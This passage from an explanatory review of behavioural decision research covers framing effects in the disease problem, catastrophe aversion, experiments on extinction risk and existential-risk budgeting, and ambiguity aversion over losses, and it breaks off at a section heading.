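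People in Japan also gambled more when only six lives were at stake. Wang argues that a small group makes people think of family and close companions, whereas a large, anonymous one gives them so little to guide them that the wording sways them. This would explain why the wording made little difference to the students for groups of 6 or 60. It fits the Japanese results less well, because the wording clearly mattered online even when six people were in danger.

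For very large catastrophes, it matters whether willingness to gamble keeps falling as the group grows. In the online dying version, it fell by 17 points between 6 and 600 people but by only about 4 between 600 and 60,000, so the decline seems to level off. Nobody asked the Japanese samples about billions of lives, so we can't tell whether they would have behaved like Wang's students.

### A study with much larger majorities

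An older study suggests the opposite. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1983. Fischhoff presumed that people naturally think of such choices in terms of deaths, so he described them that way and varied the number of deaths, from 100 to 100,000, and their probability. In every version, at least 70 percent of participants chose the gamble.

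The number of lives can't explain why Fischhoff's participants gambled so much more than the Japanese ones, because both studies included groups in the tens of thousands or more. Age probably doesn't explain it either, since a meta-analysis that Kühberger cites found no difference between younger and older adults in problems about losses. The Japanese figures also leave out the 31 percent of interviewees who gave no answer or said they didn't know. These people may have been mostly torn between the options or mostly unwilling to condemn anyone, so their answers could have moved the result in either direction.

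People's experience of disasters may also matter. Rheinberger and Treich report an experiment in which Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara showed people different sets of deadly events before giving them the disease problem. Their choices varied with the events they had just seen, which suggests that the death tolls people hear about in daily life affect how they gamble with lives. If so, the answers could differ between countries and decades, and no single percentage would describe how people in general choose.

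### Do the two versions really describe the same choice?

The strongest challenge to the disease problem is that it describes the sure option incompletely. The gamble lists both of its possible outcomes, but the sure option is worded either as "200 people will be saved," which omits the other 400, or as "400 people will die," which omits the other 200.

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people therefore read the number as a minimum. Suppose someone takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and guesses that 50 of the others will survive too. The sure option then saves 250 people, whereas the gamble saves 200 on average. If the same person takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, and guesses that 450 will die, the sure option is worse than the gamble, which kills 400 on average. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible would then choose the sure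 option in the first version and the gamble in the second. These choices are consistent and don't require any particular attitude to risk.

If many of Tversky and Kahneman's students thought that the sure option would kill more than 400 people, they weren't choosing between options with equal averages. The 78 percent who gambled would then overstate how many people gamble to escape a sure loss when the averages are equal. The instructions told students to treat the consequences as exact scientific estimates, which should have discouraged such guesses, but Mandel found that most people read the numbers in problems of this kind as minimums. In his experiments, the framing effect vanished when the options stated that the numbers were exact.

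#### Completing the descriptions

Other researchers filled in the missing half of the sure option. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the political scientist James Druckman worded it as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die," and the framing effect disappeared. But this wording adds the missing number and also mixes the language of saving with the language of dying, so Druckman's result doesn't show which change was responsible.

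Kühberger's experiments, some of them with Carmen Tanner, separated the two by using a single vocabulary. When the sure option said that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not be saved, the effect disappeared again, so it seems to depend on the missing number. The experiments also tested a shorter gamble with the sure option left unchanged. The effect also disappeared when the saving version no longer mentioned the two-thirds chance that nobody would be saved.

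Kühberger and Tanner used these deletions to test prospect theory against a rival, fuzzy-trace theory, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues explain in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021). In prospect theory, an outcome in which nobody is saved has a value of zero, so deleting it should make no difference. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people reduce the options to their gist. The saving version becomes a choice between "some people will be saved" and "some people will be saved or no one will be saved," so the sure option is clearly better. In the dying version, "some people will die" is clearly worse than "some people will die or no one will die," so people gamble. When the "no one" clause is deleted, the two options have the same gist and people have no reason to prefer either.

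The deletions therefore count against prospect theory's account of the disease problem. They don't prove fuzzy-trace theory right, because they also fit the complaint about incomplete descriptions. When the gamble's description omits an outcome, both options are incompletely described, and people can make hopeful or gloomy guesses about what is missing from either one.

#### The replies

Defenders of the framing effect answered Mandel with experiments. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reported on Data Colada that the effect survived when they added the word "exactly" to the original disease problem. In 2016, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin used examples and repeated quizzes to teach participants that saving 200 of 600 people meant that the other 400 would die. Participants who had understood this still showed a strong framing effect.

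Reading "200" as "at least 200" therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may enlarge the effect. But printing the missing number beside the stated one seems to remove the effect, even though people who have passed a quiz already know that number. The most likely reason is that people respond to what the options state and give little weight to what they could work out. Another of Kühberger's experiments supports this. When people rated each option separately, the wording changed their opinion of the sure option but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble, whose description already included both a good and a bad outcome.

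Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, whose work Kühberger reviews, argue that the wording may also convey information. Speakers tend to describe a result by the part that exceeds their expectations. Announcing that 200 people will be saved therefore seems to imply that more will survive than expected, while announcing that 400 will die seems to imply that fewer will. A listener who chooses based on this hint is responding sensibly to how people talk, even if the experimenter didn't intend it.

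The result with the complete description is the most informative about sure losses, because it comes closest to showing what people choose when the wording favors neither option. Kühberger treats Druckman's result as preliminary evidence that an even split is the right baseline. If that is correct, people who are told about both the 400 deaths and the 200 survivors have no strong common preference between the sure loss and the gamble.

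### How large is the effect?

Researchers have repeated the disease problem often enough to measure the framing effect well. They usually report its size as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, published in 1998, covered more than 100 studies and about 30,000 participants and found a d of 0.31. He and Alexander Steiger repeated it 20 years later with a correction for publication bias, which arises when studies that find nothing stay unpublished. The corrected estimate was larger, at 0.52, although such corrections normally shrink an effect.

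Two other projects avoided much of the uncertainty about unpublished studies. The Many Labs project, in which laboratories ran the same experiments and reported every result, found a d of 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found an effect of 0.61 on a very similar scale. Kühberger puts the effect at about 0.6, which is equivalent to 36 percent of people choosing the gamble in one version and 64 percent in the other.

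That effect is substantial but far smaller than the one in 1981, when the two versions differed by 50 points. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used problems like the original, Kühberger and colleagues found that 37 percent of people gambled in the gain version and 59 percent in the loss version. So on average a majority gambled to avoid the sure loss, but a much smaller one than Tversky and Kahneman's 78 percent.

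The size of the effect doesn't seem to depend much on the details of the problem. Michael DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied many details at once, including the probabilities, the order of the options and the number of lives, which ranged from 60 to 6,000. They also replaced human lives with money, animals or crops. The gap between the versions averaged about 26 points and persisted across nearly all of these changes. However, every choice about lives in this research was hypothetical, and few of the participants have probably ever had to decide which members of the public would live.

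Prospect theory's fourfold pattern implies that the framing effect should reverse when the probabilities are small enough. Kühberger and colleagues looked for this reversal in their 1999 meta-analysis but didn't find it.

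## How do people treat a small chance of losing everything?

Many people who would gamble to avoid an ordinary loss won't gamble with everything they own. *Behavioral Biases and Nonadditive Dynamics in Risk Taking* (2019) describes a choice between losing half of one's possessions for certain and tossing a coin to lose either all of them or none. The average loss is the same, and prospect theory's formulas predict that people will toss the coin. But 66 of 67 people chose the certain loss. The sample was small and the loss imaginary, but the result fits the exception that Kahneman and Tversky expected for losses large enough to force people out of their homes.

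Some people refuse to risk losing everything even when the loss is almost impossible. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment in which Olivier Chanel and Graciela Chichilnisky offered people $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, exactly one of which was deadly. About half of the participants turned down the offer, which must have been hypothetical.

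To see how cautious that is, suppose dying is as bad as losing L dollars. Swallowing a pill then costs L divided by a billion on average, so someone who simply weighs the average cost against the payment should refuse only if L is more than $220 trillion. Rheinberger and Treich report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses a figure of about $8 million per life when it evaluates safety rules. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is worth less than a cent. Prospect theory's inflated weight for small probabilities raises the price only to about $5.

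The people who refused may feel that no payment can make up for a chance of death, though they presumably accept such a chance when they cross a busy street to buy coffee. They may also have felt no difference between one in a billion and one in a thousand. The other half of the participants took the money, so we can't call either attitude normal.

### Many deaths at once

When the danger is to other people, we can ask whether one large disaster is worse than a string of small accidents that kill as many people on average. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the option in which the deaths are less bunched together. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate it with a US president and vice-president who must fly to the same ceremony, when each plane has a 1 percent chance of crashing.

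| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| They travel together | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| They travel separately | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.02 whether the two leaders travel together or separately. Travelling separately almost removes the chance of losing both, but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one. The United States accepts this trade-off because it wants at least one of them to survive.

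A family might well prefer the opposite. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four that must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. If each person takes a different plane, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all of them die and a 3 in 4 chance that nobody does. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same either way, but flying together almost eliminates the prospect of bereavement. A family that flies together is accepting the more catastrophic option in order to avoid a sure loss.

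Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 results from studies in which people chose, on behalf of others, between risks that bunch deaths together and risks that spread them out. People accepted the more bunched risk in 13 results and avoided it in three, and the other three were mixed. For example, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Sixty-seven percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20 percent thought the single accident was worse. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, but public administrators were evenly divided.

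The evidence for catastrophe aversion is thinner. In 1982, Hammerton and colleagues asked whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let all 100 run a 1 percent risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the sacrifice. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to let everyone run the risk. Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators, but these officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about more than the number of deaths. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found aversion to nuclear accidents, but people fear these more than car crashes and have less control over them.

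#### Why fairness can favor the bunched risk

Keller and Sarin also described an island where 100 people need a serum that is in short supply. A health officer can give everyone the same low dose, which leaves each person with a 10 percent chance of dying, or give 50 northerners a double dose and 50 southerners nothing, which leaves each northerner with a 5 percent chance and each southerner with a 15 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 10 in both cases, and all but one of the 53 participants chose to give everyone the same dose.

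Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal doses spread the possible death tolls slightly further from the average. But the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference so small that it is hard to believe anyone took it into account. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, people nearly always named the one they had chosen. The experiment is therefore better evidence about attitudes to favoritism than about attitudes to large accidents.

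Concern for fairness can lead people to prefer a risk that everyone dies together. Suppose a coin toss will either pick one of two people to die or decide whether both live or both die. Under either rule, each person has a 50 percent chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one. But if the coin picks a victim, one person is certain to die while the other lives. Someone who minds this inequality will prefer the toss that might kill both. Many people also dislike condemning anyone to certain death, which gives them a reason to gamble other than a taste for risk.

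Other motives probably contribute. In a study by Rheinberger, people said officials should be accountable for a series of small accidents but attributed a rare large one to chance. People also seem to become less sensitive to each extra death as the toll rises. Rheinberger estimated from choices about road accidents that the badness of a crash grows with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so a crash that kills six people is only about as bad as 4.5 crashes that kill one person each. This drop in sensitivity must be fairly strong, because people also give extra weight to small probabilities, which ought to make them more averse to rare disasters.

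Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge several limits of these studies. All the choices were hypothetical, and researchers typically asked participants to ignore what their decision would cost. Most of the problems involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. One exception, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, went up to 200 million, and participants still accepted the risk of the larger loss. Even so, we can't assume that people who would accept a rare train crash in place of many small accidents would accept a small risk of extinction on the same terms.

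### A game that one draw can end

An extinction differs from other catastrophes in that nothing comes after it, so its cost includes everything that would otherwise have followed. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, turned this idea into a game of 100 rounds. In each round, the player chooses one of two lotteries:

- The safe lottery has a 50 percent chance of paying 1 penny and otherwise pays nothing.
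- The risky lottery has a 47.5 percent chance of paying 10 pence, a 47.5 percent chance of paying nothing and a 5 percent chance of extinction.

When extinction occurs, a piggy bank on the screen turns into a mushroom cloud, and the player can't earn anything in the remaining rounds. Players keep what they have already earned in the Keep version and lose it in the Lose version.

The best strategy in the Keep version depends on V, the amount in pounds that a player can expect to earn after the current round.

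1. The safe lottery pays £0.005 on average and doesn't endanger later earnings, so it is worth 0.005 + V.
2. The risky lottery pays 0.475 × £0.10 = £0.0475 on average but leaves only a 95 percent chance of reaching the next round. It is worth 0.0475 + 0.95V.
3. The risky lottery is therefore better if 0.0425 > 0.05V, which means that V must be less than £0.85.
4. A player who takes the risk in each of n later rounds can expect to earn 0.95 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). This comes to about £0.845 for 43 rounds and £0.851 for 44.

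Taking the risk therefore raises expected earnings only when 44 or fewer rounds remain, including the current one. The best plan is to play safe for 56 rounds and take the risk in every round after that. On average it earns about £1.13, compared with £0.94 for always taking the risk and £0.50 for never taking it, which is the only one of the three plans that avoids extinction altogether.

In the Lose version, extinction also destroys past earnings, so players have more at stake as their winnings grow. The best strategy is therefore to take more risk early and become more careful later. In the final round, the risk is worth taking only if the player has less than £0.85 in the bank.

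Maier and colleagues analyzed the choices of 157 people who passed attention and comprehension checks. They estimate that halfway through the game, players took the risk about 47 percent of the time in the Keep version and 10 percent of the time in the Lose version. Risk-taking rose over time in the Keep version and fell in the Lose version, as it should. In the Lose version, people came very close to the best plan, although nobody could calculate it without a computer and the researchers hadn't guessed its shape.

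It is harder to say whether the Keep players were too cautious. Halfway through, the best plan is still to play safe, so 47 percent is far too much risk. But 23 percent of these players survived all 100 rounds, and only 10 percent would have if they had all followed the best plan, so Maier and colleagues describe them as risk-averse. In a 2023 conference abstract, *Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes*, Maier, Kellen and colleagues had instead reported that people took far too much risk in early rounds. Both descriptions may be right, because players can gamble too much early on and too little later. The survival rate may also hide large differences between players. If 14 percent never took the risk and everyone else followed the best plan, about 23 percent would survive.

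*Decision making under extinction risk*, a later and fuller publication in *Cognitive Psychology*, reports three experiments with the task and models each player's strategy separately. The players' broad strategies were again fairly good, but they took extra risks to win back losses, responded too little to the size of the stakes, and neglected the future earnings they would lose by going extinct. They were playing for only about a pound and had little reason to feel dread, so the game is a better test of whether people understand the logic of extinction than of how they would react to a real threat.

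### Paying to make extinction less likely

Governments can often pay to make a disaster less likely, but they can rarely eliminate the risk. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a similar game in which each round carried a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent risk of extinction. Extinction cost players all their past and future earnings, but every 2 pence they spent halved the risk in that round.

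The first 2 pence spent on safety reduces the risk much more when the risk is high. It cuts a 10 percent risk by 5 percentage points, so it is worth spending once a player's past and expected future earnings exceed £0.40. It cuts a 2.5 percent risk by only 1.25 points, so those earnings must exceed £1.60 before it is worth spending. Players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and more of them went extinct than would have under the best plan. We would expect this if they gave small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little. But people who spent roughly the same amount every round, without thinking much about the risk, would make the same mistakes.

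Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, found that people were similarly even in how they divided money between several dangers. They asked participants to imagine running an organization with $100 million to spend on three independent threats to humanity. Humanity survives only if it survives all three, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

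Because the chances multiply, a small increase in a low chance can help more than a large increase in a higher one. Suppose there are two threats, and humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one and a 40 percent chance of surviving the other. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent brings the overall chance to 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6 percent. Raising the 40 percent to 80 percent brings it only to 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2 percent. The first increase helps more because it more than doubles the chance of surviving one threat, while the second exactly doubles the chance of surviving the other.

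The 783 participants in the first experiment rightly gave more money to threats that money could do more to reduce. But they spread it too evenly and gave too little extra to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. In a second experiment, Elga and colleagues told some participants by what factor the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each threat. The allocations didn't improve, and more people failed a comprehension question. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers the overall risk that remains under each complete spending plan, so that nobody has to compare the threats one by one.

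Splitting money evenly between threats is a mistake that matters most when disaster is likely. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving one threat and a 99.9 percent chance of surviving another, it should spend money where it reduces the risk by the most percentage points. When survival is unlikely, an even split leaves too little money for the gravest threat. A habit of giving each cause a fair share explains this choice as well as resignation to doom does.

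### When neither option is safe

People treat a small chance of disaster differently when no option eliminates it. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand. One group chose between a small gain with no danger and a larger gain with roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing every point. The other group could lose every point with either option, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the less risky option and 15 in 10,000 for the riskier one. In both groups, the riskier option was better on average for people with fewer than 5,000 points and worse for people with more.

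A small majority chose the completely safe option when there was one, but a large majority chose the riskier option when both carried some danger. The number of points people had to lose made no noticeable difference. Perfors and Van Dam then repeated the experiment with 485 other people and made the disasters ten times as likely, so that the less risky option was much better on average for everyone. Even then, most people without a safe option chose the riskier one when playing only once, though they showed no clear preference when setting a policy for 2,000 rounds.

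People seem to notice whether an option could end in disaster but pay little attention to how likely the disaster is. If one option is safe, they prefer it because of the certainty effect. If neither is, they treat the two dangers as equal and compare the gains. Perfors and Van Dam speculate that people who can't believe a vaccine is perfectly safe might accept it more readily if reminded that going without it is also risky. Their participants had less than a dollar at stake, so we don't know whether people would pay as little attention to a fifteenfold difference in the risk of death.

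### Reading the odds and living with them

Most of these experiments told people the probabilities in advance. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, 2023) calls such choices decisions from description when people also get no feedback on the results. In decisions from experience, people learn the possible outcomes by choosing repeatedly. People tend to give rare events too much weight in decisions from description and too little in decisions from experience.

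One reason is that a short run of experience usually doesn't include the rare event. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each time, 82 percent of people who take the risk 20 times will never see it, and the activity will look safe to them. The others will see it at least once in 20 tries, which makes it look at least five times as common as it is. These impressions are accurate on average, but most people underestimate the risk. Everyone who reads a written warning, however, learns about the disaster, including those who would never have come across it themselves.

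Experience can outweigh odds that people have read, so missing information isn't the whole explanation. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) analyzed seven experiments in which 841 students chose a house in one of three villages in each of 400 rounds. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck once in 100 rounds on average and hit 90 percent of the houses. In the third, disasters struck once in 10 rounds on average and hit 9 percent of the houses. A house in either dangerous village therefore had a 0.9 percent chance of damage in any round, and the screen showed the odds throughout.

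In half of the rounds, all three villages paid nearly the same on average. Students chose the safe village 41 percent of the time, the one with rare large disasters 30 percent and the one with frequent small disasters 29 percent. When Liang and colleagues increased the damage so that the dangerous villages paid a quarter less on average, students still chose those villages 48 percent of the time. Whether the disasters were bunched together made little difference to how often students chose each village, but it did affect how they reacted. They were more likely to move away after a large disaster than after a small one. A near miss, in which the neighbors' houses were damaged but their own was not, had much less effect than a direct hit.

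But experience doesn't always make people complacent, because they remember the best and worst outcomes especially well. In *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, Guo, Simonsen and colleagues found that these outcomes still had too much influence on decisions people made up to seven days after learning the options. Someone who has lived through a flood may therefore overestimate the danger of the next one, while neighbors who recently moved in may underestimate it.

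Nobody can learn about human extinction from experience. As Maier and colleagues point out, anyone alive to think about the risk has never experienced the event. Even if the danger were substantial, people would have an unbroken record of survival. They are likely to give the danger too little weight if they judge by that record, but may give it too much if they judge by a probability they have read.

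### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

How much risk of extinction people should accept also depends on how bad they think extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78 percent of 183 Americans surveyed said it would be bad. On average, participants felt strongly that it needs to be prevented.

The researchers then asked larger samples in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The question comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Nearly everyone ranks these from best to worst in that order, but people can disagree about which step down is greater. The first step adds four times as many deaths as the second. But humanity could recover from the loss of 80 percent, whereas extinction also ends all future generations.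 Parfit therefore thought the second step was greater, and he expected most people to disagree.

Among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, only 23 percent of the British participants and 19 percent of the Americans thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was greater. Schubert and colleagues gave other participants altered versions of the question, with these results.

| Version of the question | Britain: final step is greater | United States: final step is greater |
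|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Participants are told to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The versions about zebras and sterility take attention away from people dying, and their results suggest that sympathy for the victims leads people to focus on the number of deaths. The American result for sterility could be due to chance, however. The reminder about long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who thought the final step was greater, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about the future. But the reminder also stated that extinction would leave humanity with no future, and some participants may have taken this as a hint about the answer. The utopia version both reminds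 people of the future and makes it far better than most of them expect. In the earlier American sample, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present.

People who already care about preventing extinction don't need such prompts. Schubert and colleagues asked the original question to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 thought the final step was greater.

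These judgments may help explain why two-thirds of X. T. Wang's students, when the problem described the outcomes as deaths, preferred a gamble that could end the human species to the certain death of four billion people. If most people think of future generations only when prompted, adding a sentence about those generations to the problem might reduce the number who gamble.

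## Does not knowing the odds make people prefer the sure loss?

Not knowing the odds makes people more willing to accept a sure loss when the gamble's possible loss is unlikely. When that loss is likely, most studies find that unknown odds either make little difference or make the gamble more attractive. This matters for catastrophes because most experiments on sure losses give participants exact probabilities, which nobody can supply for a disaster that has never happened.

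### Ellsberg's two problems

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described two problems that still dominate research on ambiguity. One involves two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn holds 50 of each color, but the player doesn't know how many of each are in the second. The player picks an urn and a color, draws a ball without looking, and wins $100 if the color matches.

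Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but they would rather draw from the first urn. To see why no probabilities fit these choices, let r and b be the player's probabilities of drawing red and black from the second urn.

1. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the first urn, where the chance is 0.5, must think that r is less than 0.5.
2. Someone who prefers to bet on black from the first urn must think that b is less than 0.5.
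3. If both are less than 0.5, r and b add up to less than 1. But every ball in the second urn is red or black, so they must add up to exactly 1.

A player who suspects that the second urn is short of red balls has a good reason not to bet on red from it, but also a reason to bet on black from it.

Ellsberg's other problem uses one urn. In *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016) describe a version with 10 red balls and 20 others, each either black or white. The player first chooses between a bet that wins on red, which has a 1/3 chance, and a bet that wins on black, which has a chance between 0 and 2/3. The player then chooses between a bet that wins on black or white, which has a 2/3 chance, and a bet that wins on red or white, which has a chance between 1/3 and 1. Ellsberg predicted that most people would choose the known odds both times.

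1. Choosing red over black implies that P(red) > P(black).
2. Choosing "black or white" over "red or white" implies that P(black) + P(white) > P(red) + P(white).
3. Subtracting P(white) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line.

As in the Allais paradox, the second choice is the first with the same thing added to both options, in this case a win on white. That shouldn't change which bet is better.

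People are more reliably ambiguity-averse in the two-urn problem than in the one-urn problem. Voorhoeve and colleagues cite a tally in which ambiguity-averse answers averaged 66 percent in 10 two-urn experiments and 27 percent in seven one-urn experiments. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, mentions a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 80 percent of participants were still ambiguity-averse after hearing about the paradox. Ellsberg thought such choices were deliberate. He thought people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst.

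Neither problem includes a sure option, because even a bet on the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls wins nothing half the time. Suppose someone must choose between losing $50 for certain, losing $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and losing $100 if they draw red from the urn with the unknown mix. An ambiguity-averse person prefers the coin to the urn, but may well prefer both to the sure loss.

### Comparing unknown odds with a sure loss

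Economists often use the alpha-maxmin rule to put a gamble with unknown odds on the same scale as a sure thing. The rule takes the gamble's expected value under the worst probabilities that the person considers possible, and its expected value under the best. The gamble's overall value, V, is a weighted average of the two:

V = α × (worst expected value) + (1 − α) × (best expected value)

The weight α ranges from 0, where only the best case counts, to 1, where only the worst case counts. Setting α to 1 gives the cautious rule from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

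Suppose the choice is between losing $50 for certain and losing $100 with a probability somewhere between 20 and 80 percent.

1. In the worst case, the chance of losing $100 is 80 percent and the expected value is −$80. In the best case, the chance is 20 percent and the expected value is −$20.
2. For a person with an α of 0.7, the gamble is worth 0.7 × (−80) + 0.3 × (−20) = −$62. This is worse than −$50, so they accept the sure loss.
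3. For a person with an α of 0.3, the gamble is worth 0.3 × (−80) + 0.7 × (−20) = −$38, so they gamble.

These two people have the same information and consider the same odds possible, but they weigh the worst case differently. The preference switches at an α of 0.5, where the gamble is worth −$50.

This calculation uses plain expected values and leaves out people's usual reluctance to accept a sure loss. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas, a known chance of losing $100 has to reach about 64 percent, rather than 50, to be as bad as a sure loss of $50. If we combine these formulas with the alpha-maxmin rule, a person treats a range of 20 to 80 percent like a known 64 percent only if their α is about 0.73. The pessimist with an α of 0.7 would therefore still gamble, but only barely. Ambiguity aversion has to be fairly strong to make someone accept a sure loss that they would have gambled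 to avoid at known odds.

### Are people averse to ambiguity when they can lose?

Most of the evidence for ambiguity aversion comes from bets that people can win. In *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015) asked a representative sample of 2,991 Americans about both winning and losing. Respondents chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and a box with an unknown mix. The researchers then adjusted the known box until the respondent had no preference between the two, and called the known probability at that point the matching probability. Someone with a matching probability of 60 percent for a loss would accept up to a 60 percent known chance of losing to avoid the unknown box, and is therefore ambiguity-averse.

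When purple won $15, 52 percent of respondents preferred the known box and 38 percent the unknown one. When purple meant a hypothetical loss of $15, 34 percent preferred the known box, 40 percent preferred the unknown one, and 27 percent had no preference. The average matching probability for the loss was 48.6 percent, so as a group they treated the unknown box almost like a coin toss.

Dimmock and colleagues estimate from the questions about winning that the average American has an α of 0.56 and considers any chance between 30 and 70 percent possible for the two-color box. If people consider the same range when they can lose, the average answer implies an α of about 0.47 for losses. In the earlier example, that would make the gamble worth about −$48, barely better than the sure loss of $50. But individual answers were noisy, and 42 percent of respondents contradicted an earlier choice at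 least once.

#### Likely and unlikely losses

Dimmock and colleagues asked about only one chance of losing. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) gave 501 participants €20 each and varied the chance. In the loss conditions, participants could lose all the money if someone drew a particular color from a bag of 100 chips. For the bag whose mix of colors was unknown, participants chose that color themselves before learning the rules, so they had little reason to suspect a trick.

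Kocher and colleagues first asked people to choose between known and unknown odds, then used a list of choices to measure how strong their preference was. In the conditions where people could only win or only lose, between 63 and 78 percent were close to neutral, depending on the condition. The table shows how many people chose the unknown odds in the first choice, both among everyone and among those who weren't close to neutral.

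| Bet | Everyone | People not close to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% of 72 | 15.4% of 26 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% of 71 | 71.4% of 21 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% of 73 | 64.7% of 17 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% of 73 | 28.0% of 25 |

Among people with a clear preference, most avoided unknown odds when a loss was unlikely and sought them when it was as likely as not. This finding is fragile, because most of the whole group preferred unknown odds for the unlikely loss, as the last row shows. That majority arose because about 39 of the 48 people who were close to neutral chose the unknown bag, whereas truly neutral people should have split roughly evenly. The known odds on the list rose in steps of three percentage points, so someone who slightly preferred the unknown bag could still count as neutral. We can therefore read the experiment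 as showing either a strong aversion to unknown odds in a minority or a weak preference for them in the majority.

In another condition, the bag with known odds carried a 90 percent chance of losing €10 and a 10 percent chance of winning €10. Of the 70 participants, 67 percent chose the bag with unknown odds. They may have hoped it would give them a better chance of winning.

*Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) used movements in stock indices instead of urns, and also found ambiguity aversion for unlikely losses and ambiguity seeking for likely ones, with the reverse for gains. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015), a review of the experiments, describes much the same pattern. *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* (Li, Müller and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 2011 commentary in which Ellsberg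 said he expected ambiguity seeking to be more common than aversion in some circumstances, and complained that researchers had wrongly attributed their own preoccupation with aversion to him.

If the pattern is right, people who don't know the odds are even more willing than people who do to pay to remove a remote danger, and even more willing to gamble to escape a likely loss. For likely losses, though, the average study found people closer to neutral than to ambiguity-seeking. Voorhoeve and colleagues list eight studies of moderate or likely losses that found people roughly neutral and three that found them mostly ambiguity-seeking. Four others found a shift from near-neutrality to seeking as the loss became likelier, and two found aversion.

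#### An experiment that found no switch

Voorhoeve and colleagues didn't find the pattern in their own experiment, in which 334 people in London, most of them students, played different versions of a card game based on Ellsberg's one-urn problem. In the loss versions, participants received 25 plastic coins, worth £1 each, and could lose up to 20 of them. The researchers varied the number of red cards until they found the points at which each person switched between known and unknown odds.

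In the versions about winning, about 43 percent of the results were ambiguity-averse and 20 percent were ambiguity-seeking. In the versions about losing, the figures were 46 and 22 percent. Neither difference between winning and losing was statistically significant, and telling players exactly how uncertain each bet was didn't produce the expected switch either.

One explanation is that the loss versions didn't feel much like losing. The screens told players they would keep their money if they "won," and the coins had been theirs for only a few minutes. But Kocher and colleagues also gave people the money they could lose, and their participants did treat gains and losses differently. The probabilities may also matter. The known chances in the card game were usually near 1/3 or 2/3, so the game couldn't show how people treat very unlikely or nearly certain losses.

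Every participant in the card game answered essentially the same questions four times, with different colors. Ambiguity seeking was much more common among people whose answers varied a lot, while ambiguity aversion was about equally common among consistent and inconsistent people. Some of the ambiguity seeking in other experiments may therefore come from people who answered carelessly.

### How much more will people pay to avoid unknown odds?

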